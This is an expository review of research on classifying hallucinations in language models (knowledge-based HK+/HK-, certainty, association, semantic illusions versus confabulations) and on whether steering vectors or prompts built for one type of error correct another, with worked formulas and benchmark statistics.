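# Reducing different types of hallucination in language models, and whether a fix for one type works on another

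## What hallucinations are and how they might be corrected from inside a model

In research on language models, a hallucination is fluent output that is false or that lacks support in a text the user told the model to rely on. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives a simple example of each. A model that names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia makes what researchers call a factuality error, since the capital is Riyadh. A model that receives a passage on how plastic pollution harms marine life, and answers from it that plastic disrupts recycling in cities, makes a faithfulness error. The passage doesn't contain that claim, so the answer is an error even if the claim is true. Below, "hallucination" means a false answer to a factual question when the model has no passage to consult.

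People who run a model can reduce such errors by giving it documents, training it further, or checking its drafts. Another approach leaves the trained model as it is and alters the numbers it computes while answering. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works on run-time corrections and their foundations. Of these, 48 concern changes to the model's internal states, and 29 of those date from 2026, although the review deliberately emphasised this approach. Models give false answers for different reasons, so a change that fixes one kind of false answer may do nothing for another, or make it worse.

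### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token without checking whether the resulting text is true, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In greedy decoding, the software always picks the most likely token. In sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers.

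Nearly all current models are transformers, whose parts Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe in detail. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the vector that came in. For the token at position $i$, layer $\ell$ computes

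$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell},$$

where $a$ is the contribution of the attention heads and $m$ that of the feed-forward block. The last layer's vector at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token.

The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output to it. A hidden state is the vector that holds this sum at one layer and one token position. Components in different layers can affect one another only through the residual stream, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out formally, so editing a hidden state at a middle layer can change everything that later layers compute. This is why researchers might try to correct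 a model by editing its hidden states.

### What it means for a model to hold a fact

A model's parameters are the numbers that training sets and that then stay fixed. No single parameter stores the fact that Apple owns Beats Music, yet a model can complete the phrase "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how models do this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They took about 1,200 such phrases for each of two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, and disabled parts of the computation to see how the predictions changed.

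The researchers found that models complete a phrase such as "Beats Music is owned by" in three steps. First, early feed-forward blocks add many associated attributes to the hidden state at the last token of the subject, "Beats Music". Next, information about the relation, "is owned by", moves to the final position. Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the matching attribute from the subject's hidden state. When the researchers blocked the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. The study covered only phrases that the models completed correctly, but its results suggest that recall can fail in more than one place. The attribute may never enter the subject's hidden state, or the later heads may fail to extract it.

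A simpler way to show that facts reside in parameters is to remove them. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) did this by training models on anonymised text. With no supporting passage, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text scored 40.3% on LAMA, a collection of factual queries, while its counterpart trained on anonymised text scored 3.8%.

Answering questions without a passage to consult is called closed-book question answering. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, compared it to an exam for which a student has had to memorise the material. They fine-tuned models of several sizes for this task, and scores on one trivia benchmark rose from 23.8 at 220 million parameters to 42.3 at 11 billion. They also noted that the training objective does not guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact, and that their models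 produced realistic-looking answers when uncertain.

### Three sets of questions

Most of the experiments on correcting factual answers use the same few benchmarks. The trivia benchmark just mentioned is *TriviaQA*, for which Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected 95,000 question-answer pairs from quiz and trivia websites. A typical question is "In which country did the Battle of El Alamein take place?" (Egypt). The set comes with supporting documents, which closed-book experiments leave out.

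Natural Questions is a dataset of queries that people typed into Google. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues had annotators mark the answers on Wikipedia pages. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019) describes the version without documents, which keeps only answers of at most five tokens. One query asks what the Ghost of Christmas Present sprinkles from his torch. The reference answer is "warmth", but a model that Roberts and colleagues tested answered "confetti".

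That answer was plainly wrong, but many answers that fail the automatic comparison are not. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 Natural Questions answers marked as errors and judged only 62% to be real errors. In the rest, the model had phrased a correct answer differently, given a correct answer missing from the reference list, or been asked a question whose answer depended on when it was asked. A count of hallucinations on this benchmark can therefore include many answers that are not hallucinations.

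*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception, such as "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" GPT-3 answered that it may cause arthritis. The model may have learned this falsehood from human writing, and the largest models of that time were generally the least truthful. Errors on TruthfulQA therefore often differ from errors on trivia questions, where the model has usually failed to learn or recall a name.

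### Probes and steering vectors

A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state and predicts a label, such as whether the model's answer is right. To build one, researchers run the model on many questions, record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and label each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. They then fit the classifier on some of the questions and test it on the rest. The classifier is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. If a linear probe beats chance on the test questions, the hidden state contains information about correctness that a weighted sum can extract.

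A steering vector is a list of numbers that software scales and adds to a model's hidden states at chosen layers while the model runs. According to *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), researchers usually obtain it by averaging the hidden states for each of two contrasting sets of examples and subtracting one average from the other. For hallucination, the two sets would be right and wrong answers. The model continues from the altered states, but its parameters don't change, so anyone can switch the correction off.

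Basic steering adds the same vector to the model's activations for every question, so the vector cannot supply each answer, such as a country's national animal or the discoverer of an element. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) concludes from this that steering can produce a correct answer only when the model's parameters already hold it. That seems right, apart from an occasional lucky guess, and it is the main reason to expect steering to have different results for different types of error.

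Finding a direction that detects errors is only weak evidence that steering along it will correct them. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) steered seven models, from 117 million to 7 billion parameters, along the direction its probe had found, at six strengths each. None of the 42 combinations turned a hallucinated answer into a correct one. The direction may accompany errors without causing them, or an edit at a single layer and position may be too crude; the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports a similar failure for medical hallucinations, after trying three ways of choosing what to change, including the difference of averages. These failures don't prove that steering cannot work, since Simhi and colleagues did correct a minority of errors by steering many attention heads at once in different models.

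### What can happen to a wrong answer

Suppose a model answers "Arctic fox" to the question "What is the national animal of Greenland?", for which TriviaQA gives "polar bear". If someone applies a steering vector and asks again, the model may answer "polar bear", abstain by saying that it does not know, or give another wrong answer, such as "musk ox". In the last case, the vector has changed the output without improving it.

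Whether these outcomes look different depends on what the score counts. A score that counts only false statements rates the abstention as highly as the right answer, while one that counts only right answers rates it the same as the musk ox, although a user would care a great deal about that difference. On TruthfulQA, which treats "No comment" as truthful, the best model that Lin and colleagues tested gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but answers that were both true and informative to only 21%. Their human participant scored 94% and 87%. A correction that made a model decline every question would give it a perfect truthfulness score on this benchmark, but zero coverage (the share of questions that a model answers rather than declines).

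### Two errors that look the same

The Arctic fox answer comes from a real experiment in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024). Llama-3.1-8B answered "Polar bear" when the researchers asked it the Greenland question after a few solved examples, but "Arctic fox" when they put an instruction to be truthful and accurate in front of the question. A second model that never learned the fact, and gets it wrong on every attempt, could also answer "Arctic fox". A reader who saw only the two answers could not tell the two cases apart.

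The second model's mistake is a missing-knowledge error (HK-), a wrong answer to a question that the model never gets right under a plain prompt. Llama's is an error despite knowledge (HK+), a wrong answer to a question that it gets right every time under a plain prompt. There are other ways to divide hallucinations, but this distinction directly affects the choice of remedy. Simhi and colleagues argue that a model without the fact should consult an outside source or abstain, whereas one that has it might need only a better prompt or a change to its computation.

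A model that never answers a question correctly may still have learned the fact, though. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when shown the source text up to the point where the answer appears, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which ask for the subject instead of the object. For example, a model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they could not recall 25% to 33%. So some errors that look like missing knowledge under a plain prompt probably involve facts stored in the parameters,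 and steering might help the model recall them.

Transfer is the effect that a correction built from one type of error has on another type. For example, a vector built from errors the model makes despite having the knowledge can be applied to questions where the knowledge is missing. Transfer is positive if the model then gives fewer false answers to those questions, most plausibly because it abstains more often. It is zero if the rate of false answers stays the same, even if the wording changes, and negative if the rate rises. Negative transfer is easy to overlook because a test set made up entirely of questions the model already gets wrong has no room to get worse. The harm would appear on questions the model used to decline, if the vector pushed it to commit to an answer and it guessed instead.

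Transfer in the other direction, from missing-knowledge errors to errors the model makes despite having the knowledge, has a different problem. A correction built from missing-knowledge errors might work by making the model say "I don't know". Applied to Llama and the polar bear, it would remove a false statement, but the model would still not give the right answer, which it was capable of giving. The transfer is positive if measured by the reduction in false statements, but zero if measured by the gain in right answers, or negative if the model also starts declining questions it used to answer correctly.

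Some evidence suggests that the two types of error differ inside the model. Simhi and colleagues trained a linear probe to sort answers into correct, HK+ and HK-, and it reached around 50% accuracy under mild prompts, where guessing would give 33%. The difference is real but modest, so the two types could still share a good deal of structure that a single vector could act on. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues ran steering experiments on both types, but they built a separate vector from each type and applied it only to errors of that type.

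## Deciding which types of error to separate

Researchers have proposed many ways to sort hallucinations, but most experiments don't sort them. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that most measured a single overall error rate. They also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers, and 19 said the most important distinction was between a model that lacks a fact and one that has it but uses it wrongly.

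Some proposed schemes classify errors by comparing the answer with something outside the model, such as the facts or a supplied text. Others classify them by what happened inside the model when it produced the answer. Both approaches can apply to the same wrong answer, so it can have several labels.

### Dividing by what the answer conflicts with

A factuality error contradicts the facts, and a faithfulness error departs from a supplied text or instruction. Huang gives an example where the two standards conflict: a passage names the previous holder of an office, and the question is who holds it today. A model that copies the name is faithful to the passage but factually wrong, while one that gives the current holder's name from memory is factually correct but unsupported by the passage. If the question is who held the office according to the passage, the old name is correct by both standards.

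Whether the old name is an error therefore depends on the task. Someone who wants a summary of a document mainly needs faithfulness. In closed-book question answering there is no text to be faithful to, so only factuality applies. The choice also matters when building a fix, because a fix that makes a model rely more on its passage would reinforce the outdated name.

An older division separates intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations by comparing a model's output with a source. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) restates the definitions from a 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues. An intrinsic hallucination directly contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts, so checking it takes outside information. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, illustrates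 both with an article reporting that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. The hallucination is intrinsic if a summary of the article says that the FDA rejected the vaccine, and extrinsic if it says that China has started testing a COVID-19 vaccine, even if that claim is true.

This division is useful for checking summaries, because comparing a summary with its article is enough to find an intrinsic error. But papers don't use its terms consistently. Cossio also applies "extrinsic" to output that conflicts with the training data or invents things that never existed, such as an extinct "Parisian Tiger", and a model can make that kind of error without any source text. The original definition would make every closed-book answer extrinsic, right or wrong, because there is no source to support or contradict it. The division therefore doesn't help sort errors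 on trivia questions.

### Dividing by whether the model has the fact

None of these labels explains why a model gave a wrong answer. A 2023 study of ChatGPT by Zheng and colleagues sorted errors by the step that failed. The model might never have learned the information, might have learned it but failed to recall it, or might have recalled the relevant pieces but failed to reason from one to another. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* uses the study's terms. Questions that ask for a single fact need little reasoning, so the main distinction for them is between missing-knowledge errors (HK-) and errors despite knowledge (HK+).

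Simhi and colleagues treat a model's knowledge as a spectrum, from almost no association between a question and its right answer to a strong one. HK- errors lie at the weak end, where the model fails on every attempt under a plain prompt. HK+ errors lie at the strong end, where the model succeeds on every attempt under the plain prompt but makes a mistake under a similar one. A question that the model gets right only some of the time under the plain prompt receives neither label. In *HACK*, only 3.4% to 5.3% of questions fell in this middle range, across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

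*HACK* also adds a second dimension, certainty, which the researchers measure mainly from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. Combining it with knowledge gives four types of hallucination:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **The model has the fact (HK+)** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **The model lacks the fact (HK-)** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

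Certainty misalignment, which an earlier paper called CHOKE, is a certain error despite knowledge, meaning that the model knows the right answer but gives a wrong one, with no sign of doubt in its wording or its probabilities. The researchers single it out because many safeguards make a model abstain when its certainty is low. Such a safeguard can catch hesitation and informed hedging, but it will tend to miss both this error and the other high-certainty type, the uninformed guess, in which the model had no right answer to give.

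The name "informed hedging" is a little misleading, because the model may state a false answer without expressing any doubt, even though it assigns that answer a low probability. Kim and colleagues use "confident" differently, for any response that does not explicitly express uncertainty, so they would call this answer confident despite its low probability. Two papers on confident hallucinations may therefore cover different sets of errors.

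### Dividing by what the model has learned about the subject

A model may lack a fact but have learned a great deal about the person or thing it concerns. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides hallucinations into associated ones, which depend strongly on what the model has learned about the subject, and unassociated ones, which hardly depend on it.

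To tell them apart, the researchers run the model on a prompt such as "The name of the father of [subject] is" and record the probabilities for the next token. They then block attention to the subject's tokens, so that later positions cannot draw on the information there, and record the probabilities again. If $P$ is the original distribution and $Q$ the one after blocking, the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart they are:

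$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{M(w)}+\tfrac12\sum_w Q(w)\log\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

The sums run over all tokens $w$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if blocking the subject changes nothing, and it grows as the two distributions become more different. A wrong answer counts as associated if its divergence exceeds the average for the model's correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

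Of 12,293 prompts about people, Llama-3-8B completed 3,506 correctly. It gave 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, and Mistral-7B gave similar proportions. The mix depended on how well known the person was, as estimated from Wikipedia page views. From the least-viewed people to the most-viewed, unassociated hallucinations fell from 94% to 34% of Llama's responses, while associated hallucinations rose from 1% to 14%.

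The threshold is a convention. Because it is an average, some correct answers must fall below it (unless all their divergences are equal), so an "unassociated" error can depend on its subject as much as some correct answers do. The method has the advantage of measuring a property of the computation directly, by interfering with it, whereas the HK labels rest on the answers a model gives under different prompts.

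### One error, several labels

Cheang and colleagues illustrate an associated hallucination with the sentence "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago." Obama was born in Honolulu, but the names Obama and Chicago often appear together in training text, and a model may complete the sentence from that association. The example is not from the researchers' dataset, which asks for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth and leaves out places because an answer could be a city, a state or a country.

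Whether the Chicago answer is HK+ or HK- depends on how the model answers a plain prompt. If it always answers "Honolulu" to the plain prompt, and "Chicago" only after some change to the prompt, the error is HK+. If it never answers "Honolulu" to the plain prompt, the error is HK-. If it answers "Honolulu" on some attempts and "Chicago" on others, the question falls in the middle range and gets neither label. The model could associate Obama with Chicago in any of these cases, since it can link him to both cities.

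The overlap between the two divisions is hard to work out from existing data. Cheang and colleagues recorded one answer per prompt, using greedy decoding. If their fill-in sentences served as the plain prompt, none of the resulting errors could be HK+, because an HK+ error requires the model to get the plain prompt right every time. The same model might still answer correctly when asked a direct question after a few solved examples, the format Simhi and colleagues used. To measure the overlap, someone would have to run both procedures on the same model and the same facts.

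Classifying errors by certainty also differs from classifying them by association. Cheang and colleagues found that models concentrated probability on a few tokens for associated hallucinations, as they did for correct answers, but spread it over many tokens for unassociated ones. "Chicago" would therefore probably count as a high-certainty answer. If the model has the right fact, this is a high-certainty error despite knowledge. If it lacks the fact, *HACK* would call the answer an uninformed guess, although the model produced it from a good deal of information about Obama. Cheang and colleagues' example of an unassociated hallucination is "Portland" as the birthplace of an obscure person named Brenda Johnston. An answer like that is more likely to be informed hedging, but the definitions don't guarantee it.

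Even the factuality label can differ from the others. If a user supplies a passage that wrongly gives Obama's birthplace as Chicago and asks what the passage says, "Chicago" is the faithful answer.

### Do causes predict remedies better than outward form?

In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues object to sorting hallucinations by external properties, such as whether the answer appears in the context, because errors with different mechanisms may need different remedies. In the Arctic fox example, the label "factuality error" fits both the model that has learned about the polar bear (an HK+ error) and the one that has not (an HK- error). Researchers can't use that label to predict which model a reworded prompt or a steering vector will help, but they can use HK+ and HK-.

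Some evidence comes from a prompting experiment by Simhi and colleagues (2024). They put an instruction to answer factually and precisely, "regardless of any issues in the text", before the prompts for 500 errors of each type. Across three models, two datasets and four kinds of prompt, this corrected 9% to 51% of HK+ errors but only 0.8% to 3.2% of HK- errors. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the questions. The model had failed every HK- question six times, but it had answered every HK+ question correctly six times out of six, so anything that offset the misleading prompt was likely to restore the right answer.

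The outward form of an error can help in choosing a remedy. If the supplied text contains the answer and the model contradicts it, the obvious aim is to make the model use the text. But the cause can matter too. As Huang points out, a system that searches for documents can go wrong by looking for the wrong evidence, relying on the wrong source or failing to use a passage it already has, and the wrong answer may be the same each time. An experimenter can separate these causes by supplying a verified passage, replacing it with a plausible false one, or moving it to another place in the prompt.

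A more serious objection is that researchers infer these causes from behaviour, and may infer them wrongly. No one can tell by inspecting a model's parameters whether they contain Obama's birthplace. Simhi and colleagues' instruction corrected a few HK- errors, which they attribute to mislabelling, and *HACK* acknowledges that a model may encode a fact yet consistently fail to generate it. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a corrected HK+ error counts as support while a corrected HK- error is treated as a labelling mistake rather than as evidence against the theory. *HACK* also uses steering to validate its labels, so the same results are not independent evidence that the labels predict the effects of steering. A separate test of whether the model had encoded the corrected facts would help.

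Calderon and colleagues provide such a test, and their results suggest that the risk of mislabelling depends on the model. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. If a very small model fails a question repeatedly, the fact is probably missing, whereas in a frontier model it is more likely to be present but hard to recall. By reasoning, models designed to reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts that they had not encoded. A researcher who labelled all the initial failures HK- would miss this difference.

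Kim and colleagues avoid claims about what the parameters contain. Their labels depend only on what a model outputs when they vary the wording, the instruction and the sampling settings without adding information:

- A semantic illusion is a wrong answer to a question that the model gets right under at least one variation.
- A confabulation is a wrong answer to a question that the model gets wrong under every variation without ever expressing uncertainty.
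- If the model never gives the right answer but expresses uncertainty at least once, the researchers label the case "expressed uncertainty" and do not count it as a hallucination.

This test and the HK labels can classify the same error differently. Suppose a model answers "Chicago" on every plain attempt but "Honolulu" when someone rewords the question. Simhi and colleagues would label the error HK-, while Kim and colleagues would call it a semantic illusion. The requirement for a semantic illusion is weak, though. On a typical one, Gemma answered correctly under only 17% of the 30 rewordings and Llama under 13%, so some of these successes may be lucky guesses. Trying more variations can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the confabulation rate as an upper bound on how much knowledge is inaccessible, and regard their labels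 as diagnostics, not fixed properties of the model.

The labels nevertheless predicted which errors existing methods could correct. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Seven of the methods rely on estimates of uncertainty. When the instructions asked only for an answer, these seven corrected an average of 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected and 3.9% of the confabulations. The methods received only the original question, so they could not use the rewordings used for labelling. Semantic illusions may still simply occur on easier questions, where any change is more likely to produce the right answer.

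These results weaken the claim that errors must be divided by internal cause to predict which fix will work. Researchers can learn little about how to fix an error from a single wrong answer, but they can learn a good deal from the model's answers across many prompts, even if they take no position on the cause. The HK labels are still a sensible starting point for a study of steering, because they represent the difference that steering should depend on. They are safer when the study also reports how often the model answers HK- questions correctly under other wordings.

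### What would count as a repair

The right outcome differs by type of error, and some outcomes are harder to achieve than others. For example, methods that try to supply a missing fact by bringing in outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of confabulations in tests by Kim and colleagues, possibly because the material they added often lacked that fact.

Getting a model to abstain may be easier. When Kim and colleagues included an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of wrong answers they labelled confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, and the share labelled expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The share labelled semantic illusions barely changed, from 62% to 64%. However, one expression of doubt is enough to change a confabulation's label, so answers labelled expressed uncertainty may still contain falsehoods.

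| Type of error | What would count as a repair |
|---|---|
| Factuality error, cause unknown | Elicit the fact if the model has it; otherwise supply it or decline |
| Faithfulness error | Attend to the text or instruction |
| Intrinsic hallucination | Attend to the text, and replace the claim that contradicts it |
| Extrinsic hallucination (original sense) | Attend to the text, and remove the unsupported claim; if the task allows outside facts, supply a source for it |
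| Missing-knowledge error (HK-) | Supply the fact, or decline |
| Error despite knowledge (HK+) | Elicit the fact; declining removes the falsehood but loses an answer the model could have given |
| Certain error despite knowledge | Elicit the fact; a rule that declines at low certainty will probably miss the error |
| Hesitation | Elicit the fact; declining is a partial repair |
| Uninformed guess | Supply the fact, or decline for some reason other than low certainty |
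| Informed hedging | Supply the fact, or decline because certainty is low |
| Associated hallucination | Elicit the fact if a plain prompt shows that the model has it; otherwise supply it or decline |
| Unassociated hallucination | Usually supply the fact or decline, after checking that the model cannot produce it |
| Semantic illusion | Elicit the fact |
| Confabulation | Supply the fact, or decline |

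## Labelling a model's errors by knowledge and certainty

Models differ in which facts they can recall, so researchers have to label questions HK+ or HK- separately for each model. Simhi and colleagues built an automatic procedure for this in 2024, called WACK ("Wrong Answers despite having Correct Knowledge"). *HACK* uses the same procedure with some new prompts and adds a measure of certainty.

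### Six answers to a plain prompt

The researchers draw 30,000 random questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and keep those whose reference answer is at most five tokens long. They put each question in a plain prompt after three examples, such as "What is the capital of France?" with the answer "Paris", to show the model the expected format.

The model then answers the question six times, in at most five tokens each time. It produces one answer by greedy decoding and five by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the likeliest tokens. If $p(w)$ is the model's ordinary probability for token $w$, sampling at temperature $T$ draws that token with probability

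$$p_T(w)=\frac{p(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_v p(v)^{1/T}}.$$

At a temperature of 0.5, this squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one, which makes likely tokens even likelier.

A program looks for the reference answer in each of the six outputs. If it appears in all six, the researchers treat the fact as known. If it appears in none, they label the question HK-. They drop every question in between. Llama-3.1-8B gave this split:

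| Dataset | Known (6 of 6) | Middle (1 to 5) | Missing (0 of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 66.0% (15,829) | 3.4% (816) | 30.6% (7,356) |
| Natural Questions | 30.8% (7,038) | 4.8% (1,109) | 64.4% (14,739) |

One of Llama's HK- errors was answering "12 pipers" when asked how many pipers are mentioned in the song "The Twelve Days of Christmas". The correct number is eleven.

### The same question under an altered prompt

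To find errors a model makes despite knowing the answer, the researchers ask each known question again with a different prompt. This time they use only the greedy answer. They label the case factually correct if that answer contains the reference answer, and HK+ if it doesn't. They use five kinds of altered prompt, which they call settings. The Snowballing setting appears only in the 2024 paper, and the Realistic setting only in *HACK*.

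| Setting | What comes before the question | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | An instruction to be accurate, in ten versions | One, correct |
| Persona | A plea for help with very hard questions, in the voice of one of ten characters | One, correct |
| Alice-Bob | A story about two students who only need to pass a hard test, with spelling mistakes | One, correct |
| Realistic | Mostly ordinary requests for help and instructions to an assistant, in 56 versions | One, correct |
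| Snowballing | Nothing except the examples | Three, false |

When asked for Greenland's national animal, Llama answered "Polar bear" all six times, so the fact counted as known. The altered prompt was the instruction "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate", followed by one worked example about the author of *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Llama then answered "Arctic fox", which counted as an HK+ error. If it had answered "Polar bear" again, the label would have been "factually correct". About 4% to 24% of known questions turned into HK+ errors, depending on the model, dataset and setting.

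The Truthful prompt adds an instruction to the plain prompt, but it also has one worked example instead of three. Either change could have caused the Arctic fox error. In a robustness check, removing the examples altogether changed the knowledge label of about a fifth of questions, so the number of examples matters. A control prompt with one example and no instruction would show how many HK+ errors come from the instruction itself.

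Snowballing doesn't have this problem. Its prompt has three examples, as the plain prompt does, and draws them from the same pool of questions, but gives wrong answers, such as "Berlin" for the capital of France. Its weakness is that a model that has just read three false answers may produce a fourth because it is continuing the pattern. Mistral's claim under this setting that the stars on the United States flag are red could be an error of this kind. The Alice-Bob prompt is open to a similar objection, because it casts the model as Bob, the weaker student. A correction that works on such errors might only be making the model ignore a misleading prompt.

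The Realistic setting is meant to address the objection that the prompts are artificial. It includes requests such as "Could you help me with some tricky question?", a detailed instruction based on common prompting advice, and 50 paraphrases of that instruction. But one of the 56 prompts is the Alice-Bob story, including its spelling mistakes. Four graduate students rated five of the prompts for neutrality, from 1 (very neutral) to 5 (very leading). These five averaged 2.56, compared with 3.60 for prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, so they were less leading than an attack but still somewhat leading. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that the errors these prompts induce may differ from those that arise in ordinary use.

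### Three measures of certainty

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, added certainty to the procedure, and *HACK* keeps their method. They measure certainty in three ways, all under the altered prompt that produced the error.

The simplest measure is the probability of the answer's first token, ignoring opening words such as "The answer is". For "The answer is Arctic fox", this would be the probability of "Arctic". The researchers use only the first token because they found that later ones often have high probabilities whether or not the answer is right.

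The probability gap is the difference in probability between the two most likely first tokens. Suppose the model gives "Arctic" a probability of 0.50 and "Polar" 0.45. The gap is only 0.05, which shows that the model came close to giving the other answer. If "Arctic" still had 0.50 but no other token had a probability above 0.02, the gap would be at least 0.48, and the model would look much more certain.

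Both of these measures can mistake variety of wording for doubt, since a model may split its probability between several phrasings of one answer. Semantic entropy avoids this. The model answers ten times at a temperature of 1 and once more at 0.1. A smaller language model then groups the answers by meaning, so that "Arctic fox" and "the arctic fox" fall into one cluster. The published formula is

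$$SE\approx-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\log p(c_i\mid x),$$

where $C$ is the number of clusters and $p(c_i\mid x)$ the probability of cluster $i$ given the prompt $x$. If all the answers have the same meaning, the entropy is zero, and higher values indicate less certainty.

Reimplementations of this measure need to weight each cluster by its probability when averaging. If clusters count equally, a 90% to 10% split between two meanings scores 1.20 and an even split scores 0.69, so the more certain model looks less certain. Probability weighting gives 0.33 and 0.69, which is the right order. The researchers' software probably weights by probability, because their examples include entropies of 0.14 and 0.23, and equal weighting can't give a score below 0.69 for two or more clusters whose probabilities add up to one.

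### Where certainty begins

These measures give a number, but the labels need a cut-off between certain and uncertain. The researchers choose the one that best separates wrong answers from right ones, on the assumption that right answers tend to be more certain. If $h_i$ is the certainty of wrong answer $i$ and $f_j$ that of right answer $j$, the threshold is

$$T^*=\arg\min_t\Big(\big|\{i:h_i>t\}\big|+\big|\{j:f_j<t\}\big|\Big).$$

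The vertical bars mean the number of answers in a set, so the sum counts the wrong answers above the cut-off and the right answers below it.

Suppose five wrong answers have first-token probabilities of 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.90, and five right answers have 0.40, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95. A cut-off of 0.50 misplaces three answers: the wrong ones at 0.55 and 0.90 and the right one at 0.40. A cut-off of 0.60 misplaces two, the fewest possible. Only the wrong answer at 0.90 is above this cut-off, so one of the five errors counts as certain.

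The result depends on how many right and wrong answers go into the calculation. Among known questions, right answers are far more common than wrong ones. If the example had ten times as many right answers, spread over the same values, a threshold of 0.60 would misplace eleven answers, while a threshold of 0.35 would misplace only three. The best threshold would therefore drop, and three of the five errors would count as certain. Simhi and colleagues saw the same effect in their data, so they use equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which gives a stricter threshold and fewer certain errors. Even so, 9% to 43% of HK+ errors in *HACK* counted as certain, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure.

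An error counts as "certain" here if the model's certainty exceeds a cut-off specific to that model and set of questions, so its probability need not be high. Among the published examples of certain errors, one from Gemma has a first-token probability of 0.31 and one from Mistral-Instruct has 0.99. The measures can also disagree about a single answer. The Gemma error has a semantic entropy of zero despite its low first-token probability, presumably because the sampled answers all meant the same thing. To handle such disagreement, part of *HACK* reports a strict count, which requires all three measures to exceed their thresholds, and a loose count, which requires only one.

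Unless a measure of certainty separates right from wrong answers perfectly, some answers will fall on the wrong side of any cut-off. Finding a few wrong answers above the cut-off therefore doesn't prove that high-certainty errors are a distinct type. It would be better evidence if the same questions produced high-certainty errors under different prompts, which the researchers also tested.

The thresholds come from questions for which the model has the relevant knowledge. To divide HK- errors into uninformed guesses and informed hedging, a researcher would have to apply one of these thresholds or calculate a new one, and the two could label the same error differently.

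### Can six misses be bad luck?

The knowledge labels are based on only six answers per question, one greedy and five sampled. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 20% of samples. Its greedy answer will probably be wrong, and the chance that all five samples are also wrong is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. The question would then be labelled HK-, even though the model can produce the right answer.

The low temperature makes this more likely. If the model's probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.2 for the right answer and 0.8 for a single wrong one, sampling at temperature 0.5 reduces the chance of the right answer to $0.04/(0.04+0.64)$, or about 6%. The model then has a 74% chance of missing five times in a row.

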